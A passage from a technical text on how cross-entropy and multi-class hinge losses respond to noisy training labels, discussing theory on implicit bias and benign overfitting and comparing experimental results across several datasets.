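A network usually starts with small scores, and early stopping ends training before they grow much. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, keeps them small throughout training. Both therefore hold cross-entropy in the region where symmetric noise mainly slows learning. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* gives a bound for feedforward networks without constant terms. If no input can have a score vector longer than B, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy has an expected unhinged loss within B²/2 of the best possible. At B = 0.2 the bound is 0.02,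 while the unhinged loss can fall to about −0.19. At B = 2 the bound guarantees nothing, because it is 2, which is more than the whole available range.

However, a classifier with small scores behaves like one trained with the unhinged loss, so easy examples with large coordinates can outweigh difficult ones. The rescaling argument also covers only symmetric noise. If most of a group of memos are labelled "letter", the average update pushes them towards "letter" from the first step.

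### How the right labels lose their influence

How quickly the correctly labelled examples lose their influence depends on the loss. Take 1,000 examples from two classes, 100 of them mislabelled, and suppose that the classifier gives the true class the same probability p on all of them. These are the total forces that the two groups exert:

| | 900 right labels | 100 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, p = 0.5 | 450 | 50 |
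| Logistic, p = 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Logistic, p = 0.99 | 9 | 99 |
| Hinge, before the margin | 900 | 100 |
| Hinge, past the margin | 0 | 100 |

With logistic loss, the gradients from the right and wrong labels balance at p = 1 − ρ, which is 0.9 when ρ = 0.1. With hinge loss, the right labels contribute a constant gradient up to the margin and none beyond it. The wrong labels pull the scores back inside the margin, where the right labels act again, so the scores hover around the margin.

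This balance concerns only the features that examples share. Each input also has features of its own, such as a coffee stain on one scan, and on those no correctly labelled examples counteract a wrong label. The network can raise the wrong class's score by tying it to the stain, with hardly any effect on other pages. Memorisation in high dimensions begins this way, and the forces above give no reason to expect it to be slower with cross-entropy. While the classifier strongly favours the true class, a mislabelled example exerts a force of nearly 1 under both losses. The logistic force falls to one half only when the classifier is evenly split between the two classes on that example, and by then the wrong label is half learned. The hinge force is still 1 at that point.

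### After every label fits

If the model can fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones, the hinge loss reaches zero and training stops. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the scores grow as long as training continues.

What matters for predictions is the direction in which the weights grow, since multiplying all of them by ten changes no decision. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that direction for linear classifiers. On data that some linear classifier fits completely, gradient descent on logistic loss tends to the maximum-margin classifier, the widest-gap solution that a support vector machine computes from the hinge loss. After t steps the weights are

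w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets.

This happens because the gradient from a well-fitted example shrinks exponentially as its score rises. At a score of 5 its size is about 0.0067, and at 10 it is about 0.000045, roughly 150 times smaller. Late in training, only the examples closest to the boundary still have much effect, and these determine the widest gap. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that the result extends to many losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the score, but not to losses with heavier tails.

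The direction converges extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks as 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can still improve long after its training error has reached zero. They also note that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, converge to a different direction.

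Gradient descent on the hinge loss doesn't necessarily reach the maximum margin, because it stops at the first weights with zero loss. Suppose there are two positive examples, at (1, 2) and (0, 1), and training starts from zero weights with tiny steps. Both examples contribute to the gradient until the first reaches a margin of 1, at weights of (1/7, 3/7). After that only the second contributes, and training stops at (1/7, 1). The maximum-margin solution is (0, 1), which points about 8 degrees away. With logistic loss, the weights turn slowly towards that direction, since the first example soon has almost no influence. With the hinge loss, they reach it if training includes a small penalty on the weights, as in support vector machines.

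With more than two classes, cross-entropy tends to the smallest weights for which the labelled class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. The Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins hinge losses are both zero exactly when this condition holds. With a vanishing penalty, all three losses therefore end at the same linear classifier, and wrong labels have the same effect on it. Their differences at ρ = 0.6 arise before the model has fitted every training example.

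### When squared error gives the same classifier too

With enough dimensions, the agreement goes further. In *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021) give a condition under which the limit of cross-entropy training makes the same predictions as the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly under squared error. For each class c of K, an example is coded as (K − 1)/K if it carries that label and −1/K otherwise. The smallest weights that reproduce these numbers are a weighted sum of the training inputs. The condition holds if, for every class, each input's coefficient in that sum has the same sign as that example's code.

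When the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, the model can fit each example's label almost independently of the others. The labelled class then leads every rival by exactly 1 on every training example. Every example is therefore equally far from the boundary, so all of them are support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary's position. In a simulation with four classes, 50 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the scores were 3/4 for the labelled class and −1/4 for the others, as predicted.

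How many dimensions does this take? For inputs drawn from a round Gaussian distribution, Wang and colleagues prove that the condition holds with high probability if the number of dimensions d exceeds a constant times

K²·n·log(Kn)

With ten classes and 1,000 examples, the proof requires at least 921,000 dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would require at least 65 million, but each image has only 3,072. For Gaussian clusters, the proof requires K³ instead of K² and a limit on the distance between the clusters. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and the simulation with 1,000 dimensions was far below them.

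The result for a single Gaussian distribution requires only that the labels are drawn independently given the inputs. Random flips satisfy this at any noise rate. In this regime, both losses fit each example's single label, and a linear classifier trained to the end with cross-entropy therefore has no advantage over a Crammer-Singer machine, even at ρ = 0.6.

The inputs to a deep network's last layer can also meet the condition without so many dimensions. Networks trained far past zero training error tend to map all examples with the same label to nearly the same point, and to spread the points for different labels evenly. Wang and colleagues prove that their condition holds when this collapse is perfect and every class has the same number of examples. Retraining the last layer on such features gives the same accuracy with cross-entropy and with squared error. If the network has memorised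 wrong labels, however, the collapsed groups also contain the mislabelled examples, and changing the last layer's loss does not remove them.

### When fitting every wrong label is harmless

A model can fit every label in a noisy training set, including the wrong ones, and still predict new inputs about as well as the best possible classifier. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Let each of N inputs have length 1 and consist of two parts. One part lies along a direction that shows the true class and makes up a share γ of the squared length. The other part is individual to the input and perpendicular to that direction and to the individual parts of all other training inputs. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the maximum-margin classifier gets the following contribution to each score from the shared direction, counted towards the true class:

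A = Nγ(1 − 2ρ)/(1 − γ + Nγ)

The individual part supplies whatever is missing to reach the margin, which is 1 − A for a correctly labelled example and 1 + A for a mislabelled one. A new input gets the same A from the shared direction. Its own individual part is almost perpendicular to those in the training set, so in d dimensions it adds only a random amount with a typical size of about √(N/d). For 1,000 examples, a million dimensions and ρ = 0.1, the numbers are these:

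| Signal share γ | Contribution A | Typical random part | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.023 | practically 0 |

The classifier fits all 100 wrong labels in every row. In the lower two rows they do little damage, because the classifier fits them using features that new inputs don't have. The boundary between harmful and harmless is where A is about as large as the random part. For weak signals, this means γ is of the order of 1/√(Nd).

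The earlier estimate that a memorising network has an accuracy of 1 − ρ assumed the opposite, that a new input resembles particular training examples and is given their labels. This may well happen to a memo that comes from the same office as a mislabelled memo and uses the same form. High dimension alone therefore does not protect the network from wrong labels if the data contains near-duplicates.

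*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) proves a more general version for two clusters of points. It extends work by Hashimoto and colleagues to classifiers with a constant term and allows for distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian. As the number of dimensions grows, the bound on the test error falls to ρ, the error of a perfect classifier on equally noisy test labels. The theorem requires a minimum distance between the clusters and a large number of dimensions, and for round clusters the constant term doesn't change these requirements. Even with the mildest tails the theorem covers, the number of dimensions must be proportional to the cube of the number of examples, which means a billion dimensions for 1,000 examples if the constant of proportionality is 1.

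For clusters stretched in some directions, the constant term can add a requirement that contains the factor 1/ρ. This factor is largest when wrong labels are rare, although Kondo takes it to mean that high noise requires more dimensions. The proof requires the inputs to be perpendicular to within an error proportional to ρ, so that step is harder when the noise rate is low. Kondo concedes that such factors may come from the method of proof.

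The Gaussian clusters of Wang and colleagues have no flipped labels, so their error bound for the clusters concerns fitting noisy inputs. Their other model draws each label at random from softmax probabilities, so some labels differ from the most probable class. In that model, the classifier approaches the lowest possible error if a few high-variance directions carry the signal and there are far more low-variance directions than examples. The classifier uses the low-variance directions to fit the unlikely labels, as it uses the individual parts in the calculation above.

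Almost all the results for neural networks also require many more dimensions than data points. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes this requirement and instead studies data of fixed dimension, which it describes as often more realistic. None of these theorems therefore shows that memorised labels are harmless for ordinary image or text classifiers, and the experiments described earlier found substantial harm.

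### Harmless fitting with the hinge loss

Most proofs of harmless fitting concern logistic loss, because its limit is known. In *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, George, Murray and colleagues (2023) worked out a case for the hinge loss, using a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The data follow the two-part model above, with individual parts that are only nearly perpendicular. Each class has n examples, of which k, a small fraction, have flipped labels.

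The outcome depends on the signal share γ. Up to constants, George and colleagues prove the following:

| Signal share γ | Wrong training labels | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/√(nd) | All fitted | At least 1/8 |
| From √(log n/d) to 1/n | All fitted | Close to 0 |
| From 1/n to 1/k | None fitted | Close to 0 |

The lowest boundary matches the calculation for a linear classifier. Since a perfect classifier exists for any γ above zero, the errors in the first row come from training, not from ambiguity in the data. The proof does not determine the outcome between the first two rows.

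In the lower two rows, training has two phases. At first, the correctly labelled examples, which are the majority, all push along the signal direction until their loss is close to zero. They then hover around the margin, as in the two-class table of forces, while the mislabelled examples continue to push. To fit a mislabelled example, the network needs at least one ReLU unit that responds to it and can raise the score of its wrong label. In the middle row, such a unit remains for every mislabelled example. In the last row, the correctly labelled examples switch all of these units off. The network then outputs zero for the mislabelled example, so its hinge loss stays at 1 and it has no further influence.

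That protection comes from the ReLU units as much as from the loss, since a unit that is off passes on no gradient under logistic loss either. George and colleagues cite two proofs for logistic loss, by Frei and colleagues and by Xu and Gu, that fitting wrong labels is harmless for γ from roughly 1/√(nd) to 1/n. The range for the hinge loss starts about √n times higher. However, the proofs use different networks and noise distributions, and all the ranges are only sufficient conditions, so this difference doesn't establish an advantage for cross-entropy. George and colleagues also say that it is poorly understood which solution the hinge loss favours in such networks.

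### Fresh flips and fixed flips

Memorisation can also hurt generalisation when every label is correct. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse a small convolutional network on two-class data in which each input consists of a weak signal patch and a patch of pure noise. Ordinary gradient descent on logistic loss drives the training loss towards zero by fitting the noise patches, but the test error stays at 0.24 or more.

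Their remedy is to flip a small, newly drawn random share of the labels at every step. The training loss then no longer goes to zero, but the test error becomes very small if the dimension is large compared with the square of the number of examples. In an experiment on a subset of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the images, this method also did better than ordinary training, and the gap widened as the images became noisier.

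Fresh flips help because they push an example's individual features in both directions. With a 10% chance of a flip, the right label pushes the score up with an average force of 0.9(1 − p), and the flipped label pushes it down with an average force of 0.1p. These forces balance at p = 0.9, or a score of 2.2, so the network stops strengthening the link between the label and the noise patch. Meanwhile, it keeps learning the signal patch from all the examples together. A fixed wrong label does not protect its own example in this way, because it pushes in the same direction at every step.

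### When a few wrong labels help

Fixed wrong labels can nevertheless be useful to a model that is too small to memorise them. Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, study this for linear classifiers with two classes. Averaged over the random flips, the noisy training loss is

(1 − 2ρ) × [clean loss + λ × random-label loss], with λ = 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ)

The random-label loss is the average of the losses under the two possible labels. It is the two-class version of the label-independent part of the loss from the previous section. It grows roughly in proportion to the size of the weights, so wrong labels act like a penalty on large weights, with λ = 0.02 at a noise rate of 1% and λ = 0.25 at 10%.

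Logistic regression needs such a penalty when the training data are separable. Without one the weights grow for ever, and a mistake on a new input can then cost an enormous loss. With a few flipped labels that the model cannot fit, the weights stay finite. Lee and Barber prove that the expected loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

√ρ + √(d·log n/n)/√ρ

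The first term is the bias caused by the wrong labels, and the second is the random error left in the weights when the penalty is too weak. The bound is smallest at a noise rate proportional to √(d·log n/n), so the useful share of wrong labels shrinks as the dataset grows. A rate of ρ = 1/n can be too low, because there is a 37% chance that no label flips, and then the data remain separable and logistic loss still has no minimum.

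The theorem only bounds the loss, so it does not show that label noise increases the number of correct predictions. Its upper bound may not reflect the best noise rate for a given dataset. If the clean loss already has a minimum, as the hinge loss does on separable data, a smaller noise rate or none may be better. An ordinary penalty can also keep the weights small without changing the labels. On Long and Servedio's three points, the same label-independent term makes the linear classifier fail.

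## Experiments that compare the losses directly

For unlimited data, theory predicts that cross-entropy and both multi-class hinge losses should find the true class while it has a majority of the labels. If symmetric noise removes that majority, only the Crammer-Singer loss should fail. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with 15 losses, including these three, at noise levels above and below this threshold.

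### Fifteen losses, one recipe

Zhu and colleagues used seven datasets with between 11 and 1,000 classes. Four are tables of numbers: Vowel (speech sounds), Letter (printed letters), News20 (newsgroup posts) and ALOI (photographed objects, each described by 128 features). The other three contain images: Kuzushiji-49 (handwritten Japanese characters), CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They trained models with every loss on clean labels, on labels with symmetric noise at redraw probabilities ξ of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and on labels with class-dependent noise at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

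They used a small network with one hidden layer for the tables and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for the images. They ran each setting five times, holding back a different fifth of the training data for validation each time. The noise affected the training and validation labels but not the test labels. For each loss, they chose among learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and kept the network from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. Noisy validation labels are good enough for that choice under symmetric noise, because such noise preserves the ranking of classifiers. With every loss, they used a weight decay of 0.005 and trained for 100 epochs on the tables and 30 on the images.

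### A collapse on the expected side of the threshold

The results on Kuzushiji-49 fit the theory best. With 49 classes, a guess is right about 2% of the time. The accuracies on clean test labels were these:

| Redraw probability ξ | Noise rate ρ | Share of labels naming the true class | Cross-entropy | Weston-Watkins | Crammer-Singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
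| 0.3 | 0.29 | 71% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 41% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 12% | 29.4% | 26.3% | 2.1% |

All three losses do equally well on clean labels, so the later differences come from the noise. At ξ = 0.6, the true class is still about 34 times as common among the labels as any single wrong class. Cross-entropy and Weston-Watkins drop 11 to 17 points compared with clean labels, while Crammer-Singer falls almost to chance level.

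The experiment doesn't show whether the collapse happens at exactly one half, because it included no setting between 71% and 41%. Crammer-Singer is also 7 points behind cross-entropy at ξ = 0.3, where the theory predicts no difference. The standard deviation across its five runs there was 3.0 points, compared with 0.1 for cross-entropy, so its training may already have been unstable.

Weston-Watkins also loses more accuracy than cross-entropy, although symmetric noise leaves the true class alone in its top tier at all these rates. At ξ = 0.6, its highest-scoring class is right less often than that of cross-entropy (80.1% against 85.5%), but its top five include the right class more often (94.8% against 93.2%), even in most cases where its first choice is wrong. This may be because a network treats similar characters partly alike, so some labels of one character in effect count towards its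 lookalikes. Weston-Watkins tends to tie classes that each have more than 1/K of the labels, whereas cross-entropy still separates them.

The class-dependent noise on this dataset changes some of each class's labels to the next class on the list. At a rate of 0.3, each class keeps 70% of its labels, and cross-entropy still reaches 95.2% accuracy, Weston-Watkins 94.5% and Crammer-Singer 91.2%. At 0.5, the true class and its replacement are equally common, so even a perfect learner could only guess between them. Accuracy falls to 47.7% for cross-entropy, 49.8% for Weston-Watkins and 37.1% for Crammer-Singer.

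At that rate, the right class is among the two highest-scoring classes for 96.1% of the images with cross-entropy and 96.8% with Weston-Watkins, but only 60.0% with Crammer-Singer. When two classes each have half of the labels, the expected Crammer-Singer loss is 1 if both lead the other 47 classes by the same amount, and also 1 if all 49 classes tie. The loss therefore doesn't reward separating the two plausible classes from the rest. The expected Weston-Watkins loss falls from 48 when all classes tie to 1 when the two plausible classes lead by 1.

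### The other six datasets

The threshold is almost the same in every dataset. At ξ = 0.6, the true class keeps between 40% and 45% of the labels, so Crammer-Singer should fail everywhere. This table shows the accuracy on clean labels, followed by the accuracy at ξ = 0.6:

| Dataset (classes) | Cross-entropy | Weston-Watkins | Crammer-Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel (11) | 63.0 → 41.0 | 58.0 → 34.1 | 70.1 → 32.9 |
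| News20 (20) | 62.0 → 14.5 | 53.2 → 23.7 | 77.5 → 55.3 |
| Letter (26) | 74.2 → 56.9 | 65.3 → 56.1 | 71.5 → 60.6 |
| Kuzushiji-49 (49) | 96.9 → 85.5 | 97.1 → 80.1 | 97.0 → 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 59.5 → 32.0 | 50.2 → 21.3 | 11.0 → 1.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 47.7 → 14.5 | 31.3 → 10.2 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| ALOI (1,000) | 75.7 → 40.9 | 57.3 → 24.2 | 84.5 → 30.2 |

On News20, the result is the opposite of the one on Kuzushiji-49. Crammer-Singer is ahead of cross-entropy in all seven settings. At ξ = 0.6, its accuracy is 55.3%, compared with 14.5% for cross-entropy. If a prediction counts as correct when the true class is among the two highest-scoring classes, the accuracies are 69.2% and 22.2%. On Letter, Crammer-Singer is behind cross-entropy on clean labels and at ξ = 0.3 but ahead at 0.6 and 0.9, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

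A partial explanation is that these networks stop before they reach the minimum. The analysis of the forces on the scores in the previous section suggested that Crammer-Singer would learn the true class on about three quarters of the inputs at this noise rate before progress stalls. Its accuracy is 85% of the clean level on Letter and 71% on News20, which roughly fits that estimate, but only 36% on ALOI and 7% on Kuzushiji-49. The same loss can therefore keep most of its accuracy or lose nearly all of it at nearly the same noise rate, and the label shares alone aren't enough to predict which.

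The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results can't be used to judge Crammer-Singer's noise tolerance, because the loss fails on both datasets even with clean labels. On clean CIFAR-100 it reaches 11% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for cross-entropy, which is a failure of optimisation. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since the small network trains well with this loss on the 1,000 classes of ALOI. The same problem may have contributed to the collapse on Kuzushiji-49, which also used ResNet-18, by making the network fail under only moderate noise.

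Cross-entropy has higher accuracy than Crammer-Singer in 31 of the 49 combinations of dataset and noise setting, including all 14 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On the other five datasets, Crammer-Singer is ahead in 18 combinations and cross-entropy in 17. Some of these differences are too small to matter. Vowel, for example, has only 990 examples, 99 of them in the test set, so a single test example changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

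Cross-entropy is more accurate than Weston-Watkins in 42 of the 49 combinations. It is also more accurate on six of the seven datasets without noise, so much of this advantage is unrelated to wrong labels. At ξ = 0.6 on Letter, News20 and Tiny-ImageNet, Weston-Watkins keeps a larger fraction of its clean accuracy than cross-entropy does.

### Average ranks

Zhu and colleagues ranked the 15 losses in each of the 49 combinations, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. For ordinary accuracy, cross-entropy has an average rank of 4.7, Weston-Watkins 7.7, Crammer-Singer 8.7 and MAE 14.7. Two of their own losses ranked best, the temperature formula introduced earlier (2.4) and a version that adapts the temperature to each example (2.2).

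Crammer-Singer's average rank does not show how much its rank varies across the combinations. The standard deviation is 4.9, the largest of all 15 losses, compared with 1.9 for cross-entropy. Someone who cannot test the losses before choosing one therefore has good reason to prefer cross-entropy, mainly because it is more consistent.

MAE's last place is a reason for caution about the whole ranking. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, MAE kept 98% accuracy on MNIST with 60% of the labels wrong. Here, even with clean labels, its accuracy is at or near chance, at 5.0% on the 20 classes of News20 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues take these poor results as evidence that consistency matters for learning from noisy data. But their overview lists MAE as consistent for the top class, so a lack of consistency can't explain why its top class is almost always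 wrong. More likely, MAE does not train under this recipe.

### How weight decay can erase a signal

The fixed weight decay may explain much of this. In a network with a hidden layer, it can do more than shrink the scores. Take the simplest case, a single path through the network with score a·b·x, where x is the value of a feature and a and b are the weights of the two layers. If the labels push the score up with an average force F and the weight decay is w, the weights change at the rates

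a: F·x·b − w·a

b: F·x·a − w·b

When a and b are equal, both grow only if F·x is larger than w. Otherwise they shrink to zero and the network loses the feature.

Suppose a feature has the value 0.2 in one of 20 equally common classes and is zero in the others. With equal scores and clean labels, cross-entropy exerts a force of 0.95 on one example in 20, so the average of force times feature value is 0.0095. This is above the weight decay of 0.005, so the network learns the feature. Symmetric noise with ξ = 0.6 multiplies the force by 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.0038, and the network loses the feature. With 20 classes, MAE in the form that Zhu and colleagues use starts with a tenth of the force of cross-entropy, so the average is 0.00095 and the network loses the feature even without noise.

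The clean accuracies on News20 partly agree with this calculation. Squared error on the softmax probabilities has the same small initial force as MAE, and it reaches only 7.9%. Cross-entropy reaches 62.0%, which is also far below the 92.3% that one of the new losses reaches with the same network. If weight decay is the reason, the steep fall of cross-entropy to 14.5% at ξ = 0.6 comes from the training recipe, and a smaller weight decay would have prevented much of it.

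But this explanation is incomplete. At equal scores, the Weston-Watkins gradient on News20 is 20 times as large as the cross-entropy gradient, so the same weight decay should hardly affect it. Yet its clean accuracy is even lower, at 53.2%. Crammer-Singer's initial gradient on the labelled class is about as large as cross-entropy's. It stays at full size until the margin is reached, while cross-entropy's shrinks as the probability of the labelled class rises, but nobody has shown that this accounts for a difference of 40 points.

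### Learning rates, training length and normalised scores

The choice of learning rates also puts Weston-Watkins at a disadvantage. Because its gradient at equal scores is K times as large as that of cross-entropy, its lowest rate, 0.001, acts like a cross-entropy rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the highest that cross-entropy could use, and like a rate of 1 on ALOI. On clean labels, Weston-Watkins matches cross-entropy on Kuzushiji-49 but trails it by 9 points on CIFAR-100, 16 on Tiny-ImageNet and 18 on ALOI, as one would expect if the steps became too large with more classes. But it also trails by 9 points on Letter, where the two ranges of effective step sizes overlap, so there must be another cause as well.

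Thirty epochs is a short training run for photographs. With clean labels, the cross-entropy network reached 59.5% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the 58.7% that Zhang and Sabuncu's deeper network reached with roughly 20% of its labels wrong. Short training, early stopping and heavy weight decay all limit memorisation. The comparison therefore covers networks that mostly stop training before they fit the wrong labels, and it gives little information about which loss does better when training continues until the network fits every label.

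A separate test on 50 classes of WebVision shows how much training settings can affect a comparison between losses. Under Zhu and colleagues' own settings, the Jensen-Shannon loss, a blend of cross-entropy and MAE, scored at least 2.4 points below the best of their new losses. The inventors of the Jensen-Shannon loss had trained for more epochs, used a larger weight decay and tuned the learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues adopted those settings, their loss reached 70.80%, compared with the 70.36% reported for the Jensen-Shannon loss.

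The scaling of the scores also matters. Zhu and colleagues divide each example's scores by their average absolute value. They say they do this because the temperature in their own losses would otherwise affect large and small scores differently, but they don't state whether they also did it for the other 13 losses. Shrinking all of an example's scores by the same factor leaves the normalised scores unchanged, so weight decay cannot flatten them. At a temperature of 1, the new loss is cross-entropy with a margin of 0.1, yet the tuned version beats ordinary cross-entropy on clean News20 by 30 points. Such a small margin is unlikely to explain that gap, and the normalisation or the choice among three temperatures is a more likely cause.

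Zhu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were introducing a new loss and set the conditions for the losses it was compared with. This is a good reason to be cautious about the first two places in the ranking. It matters less for the comparison between cross-entropy and the hinge losses, because the paper's main claim doesn't depend on which of the older losses did better.

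### From hinge to cross-entropy in one network

The most informative comparison in the paper is a small test on CIFAR-100 that varies the loss's temperature, λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 turns the Crammer-Singer loss into cross-entropy with a margin, while the network, weight decay and normalisation stay the same. At λ = 0.1, the loss is close enough to Crammer-Singer to behave somewhat like it but smooth enough to train with.

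The paper gives accuracies on the validation data, whose labels are noisy. For symmetric noise, one can work out the accuracy a on the true classes, because the network's prediction for a held-out image is independent of the random redraw:

agreement with noisy labels = (1 − ξ)·a + ξ/K

At ξ = 0.6, for example, agreement of 13.5% at λ = 0.1 corresponds to an accuracy of 32.2%. The converted figures are these:

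| Redraw probability ξ | λ = 0.1 (near Crammer-Singer) | λ = 1 (cross-entropy with a margin) | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.9% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.6 | 32.2% | 38.7% | 35.4% |

The loss nearer to the hinge is two points better than cross-entropy on clean labels and still better when the true class has 70% of the labels. When the true class has only 41%, cross-entropy is ahead by more than six points. The order changes between the same two noise levels where the collapse on Kuzushiji-49 happens, but here the hinge-like loss trains properly on clean data, so a failure to optimise there can't explain the change.

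Class-dependent noise gives a consistent result. On CIFAR-100, this noise also moves labels to the next class, so the true class keeps its majority as long as the noise rate is below one half. Predictions match the noisy labels more often with λ = 0.1 than with λ = 1, by 59.3% to 56.5% at a noise rate of 0.1 and by 43.2% to 40.1% at 0.3. At 0.5, where the true class no longer has a majority, the two match rates are nearly equal, at 32.0% and 32.3%.

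The test used one dataset and one type of network, and its figures for symmetric noise and clean labels are up to eight points higher than the same loss's test accuracies, so the differences between columns are more reliable than the absolute figures. A loss at λ = 0.1 is also consistent, unlike Crammer-Singer itself, though its small lead under heavy noise is easily lost in training. The test supports only the claim that cross-entropy does better than a Crammer-Singer-like loss once the true class no longer has a majority. While the true class still has a majority, the hinge-like loss may be slightly better.

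### Hinge losses ahead on MNIST

An older paper, *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (Janocha and Czarnecki, 2017), compared 12 losses on MNIST while changing a growing share of the training labels. The networks had zero to five hidden layers of 512 units, with 50% dropout. In the deep networks, the hinge losses and MAE held up well against wrong labels, better than cross-entropy, but in the linear model, which has no hidden layer, cross-entropy was more robust than the hinge losses.

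Their hinge loss was neither Crammer-Singer nor Weston-Watkins. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

one-versus-rest hinge = Σₖ max(0, ½ − t(k)·s(k))

where t(k) is +1 for the labelled class and −1 for every other class. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the best score for a class is +½ if the class has more than half of the labels and −½ if it has less. When no class has a majority, all scores therefore tie at −½, just as they tie under Crammer-Singer. The theory gives this hinge loss no advantage over cross-entropy at any noise rate, so the result for deep networks must come from how they train.

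Janocha and Czarnecki offer an explanation that works for MAE but not for the hinge loss. They point out that a single badly misclassified example has an enormous effect on cross-entropy but a minor one on MAE. The hinge loss, though, grows as fast as cross-entropy on such an example. They also observe that losses that cannot bring the training error to zero are often robust. In a test with 800 random points and random labels, MAE was among the losses that struggled to fit the labels, while cross-entropy and the hinge losses fitted them.

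The length of training may be part of the explanation. All the MNIST networks ran for 100,000 steps of 100 images, about 167 passes over the 60,000 training images, which is long enough to memorise the labels. The noise experiments tracked test accuracy throughout training instead of stopping at its best point. Once a network has memorised the labels, the hinge loss gives no further gradient, while cross-entropy keeps widening the lead of every memorised label, including the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues stopped early, which would remove most of any advantage the hinge loss gains this way. No experiment has varied only the stopping rule, so this explanation remains a guess.

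The comparison has weaknesses. Every loss used the same learning rate, 0.00003. The optimiser, Adam, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a loss with larger gradients did not automatically produce larger steps. But the best rate may still differ between losses, and a loss that slows learning also slows memorisation. The results under label noise appear only as curves for a single easy dataset, which makes the size of the advantage hard to judge.

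For linear models on MNIST, logistic loss was more robust to label noise than hinge loss. The order was reversed on the three points of Long and Servedio, where logistic loss failed at about half the noise rate at which hinge loss failed. Neither loss therefore seems to be more robust for linear models in general.

### Support vector machines without cross-entropy

Comparisons among hinge losses have a longer history. In *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) compared nine multi-class support vector machines, using linear and Gaussian kernels. A Gaussian kernel lets the machine draw curved boundaries by measuring how close an input is to the training examples. The experiment didn't include cross-entropy, so it can't show how cross-entropy and hinge losses differ in their response to corrupted labels, but it is relevant to choosing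 a hinge loss for that comparison.

Most of these machines fit into a common scheme. It first measures the margin by which the classifier meets or misses each requirement, then applies a two-class loss such as the hinge, and finally combines the shortfalls into one number. Weston-Watkins and Crammer-Singer differ only in this last step. The machines then minimise

½ × (squared size of the weights) + C × (sum of the losses)

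where the user chooses C. With many classes, the Weston-Watkins sum can be far larger than the Crammer-Singer maximum, so the same C means a weaker penalty on the weights. A fair comparison has to tune C for each machine separately. The common weight decay in Zhu and colleagues' experiment raises the same problem for networks.

Doğan and colleagues recommend the Weston-Watkins machine, which was accurate on their benchmarks and comparatively fast to train. When training time is the main concern, they suggest one-versus-all, which trains one two-class machine per class. In their simulations with massive label noise, Weston-Watkins succeeded and Crammer-Singer did not, which is consistent with the later results on Kuzushiji-49. Yet Crammer-Singer was the more widely used of the two at the time. According to Doğan and colleagues, users mostly chose a machine by training time and available software,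 and efficient training algorithms for Weston-Watkins had been lacking.

The original machines also differ in that Weston and Watkins included a constant term in the scores and Crammer and Singer did not. As the three-point example showed, a constant term can determine whether a linear classifier is robust to label noise, so comparing the original machines does not isolate the effect of the loss. The common scheme allows either machine to be used with or without a constant term.

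Doğan and colleagues also prove that the loss alone does not determine what a machine learns. With a flexible kernel and suitable settings, the Weston-Watkins and one-versus-all machines approach the lowest possible error as the data grow, even though their losses are inconsistent.

Of these experiments, the ones with linear kernels may be the closest to the current practice of training only a new last layer on the fixed features of a pretrained model. The networks of Zhu and colleagues and of Janocha and Czarnecki also had to learn their features from the noisy labels. If Crammer-Singer fails on ResNet-18 mainly because the network can't learn good features with it, it might work when the features are already learned. The limit of one half would still apply to such a classifier wherever the features are rich enough for it to treat each kind of input separately.

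## Label changes chosen to do the most harm

Random flips are scattered, so the correct label's majority becomes clearer with more data. An attacker can instead concentrate the changes in one part of the data until the wrong label has the majority there. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker can still change the same share of it.

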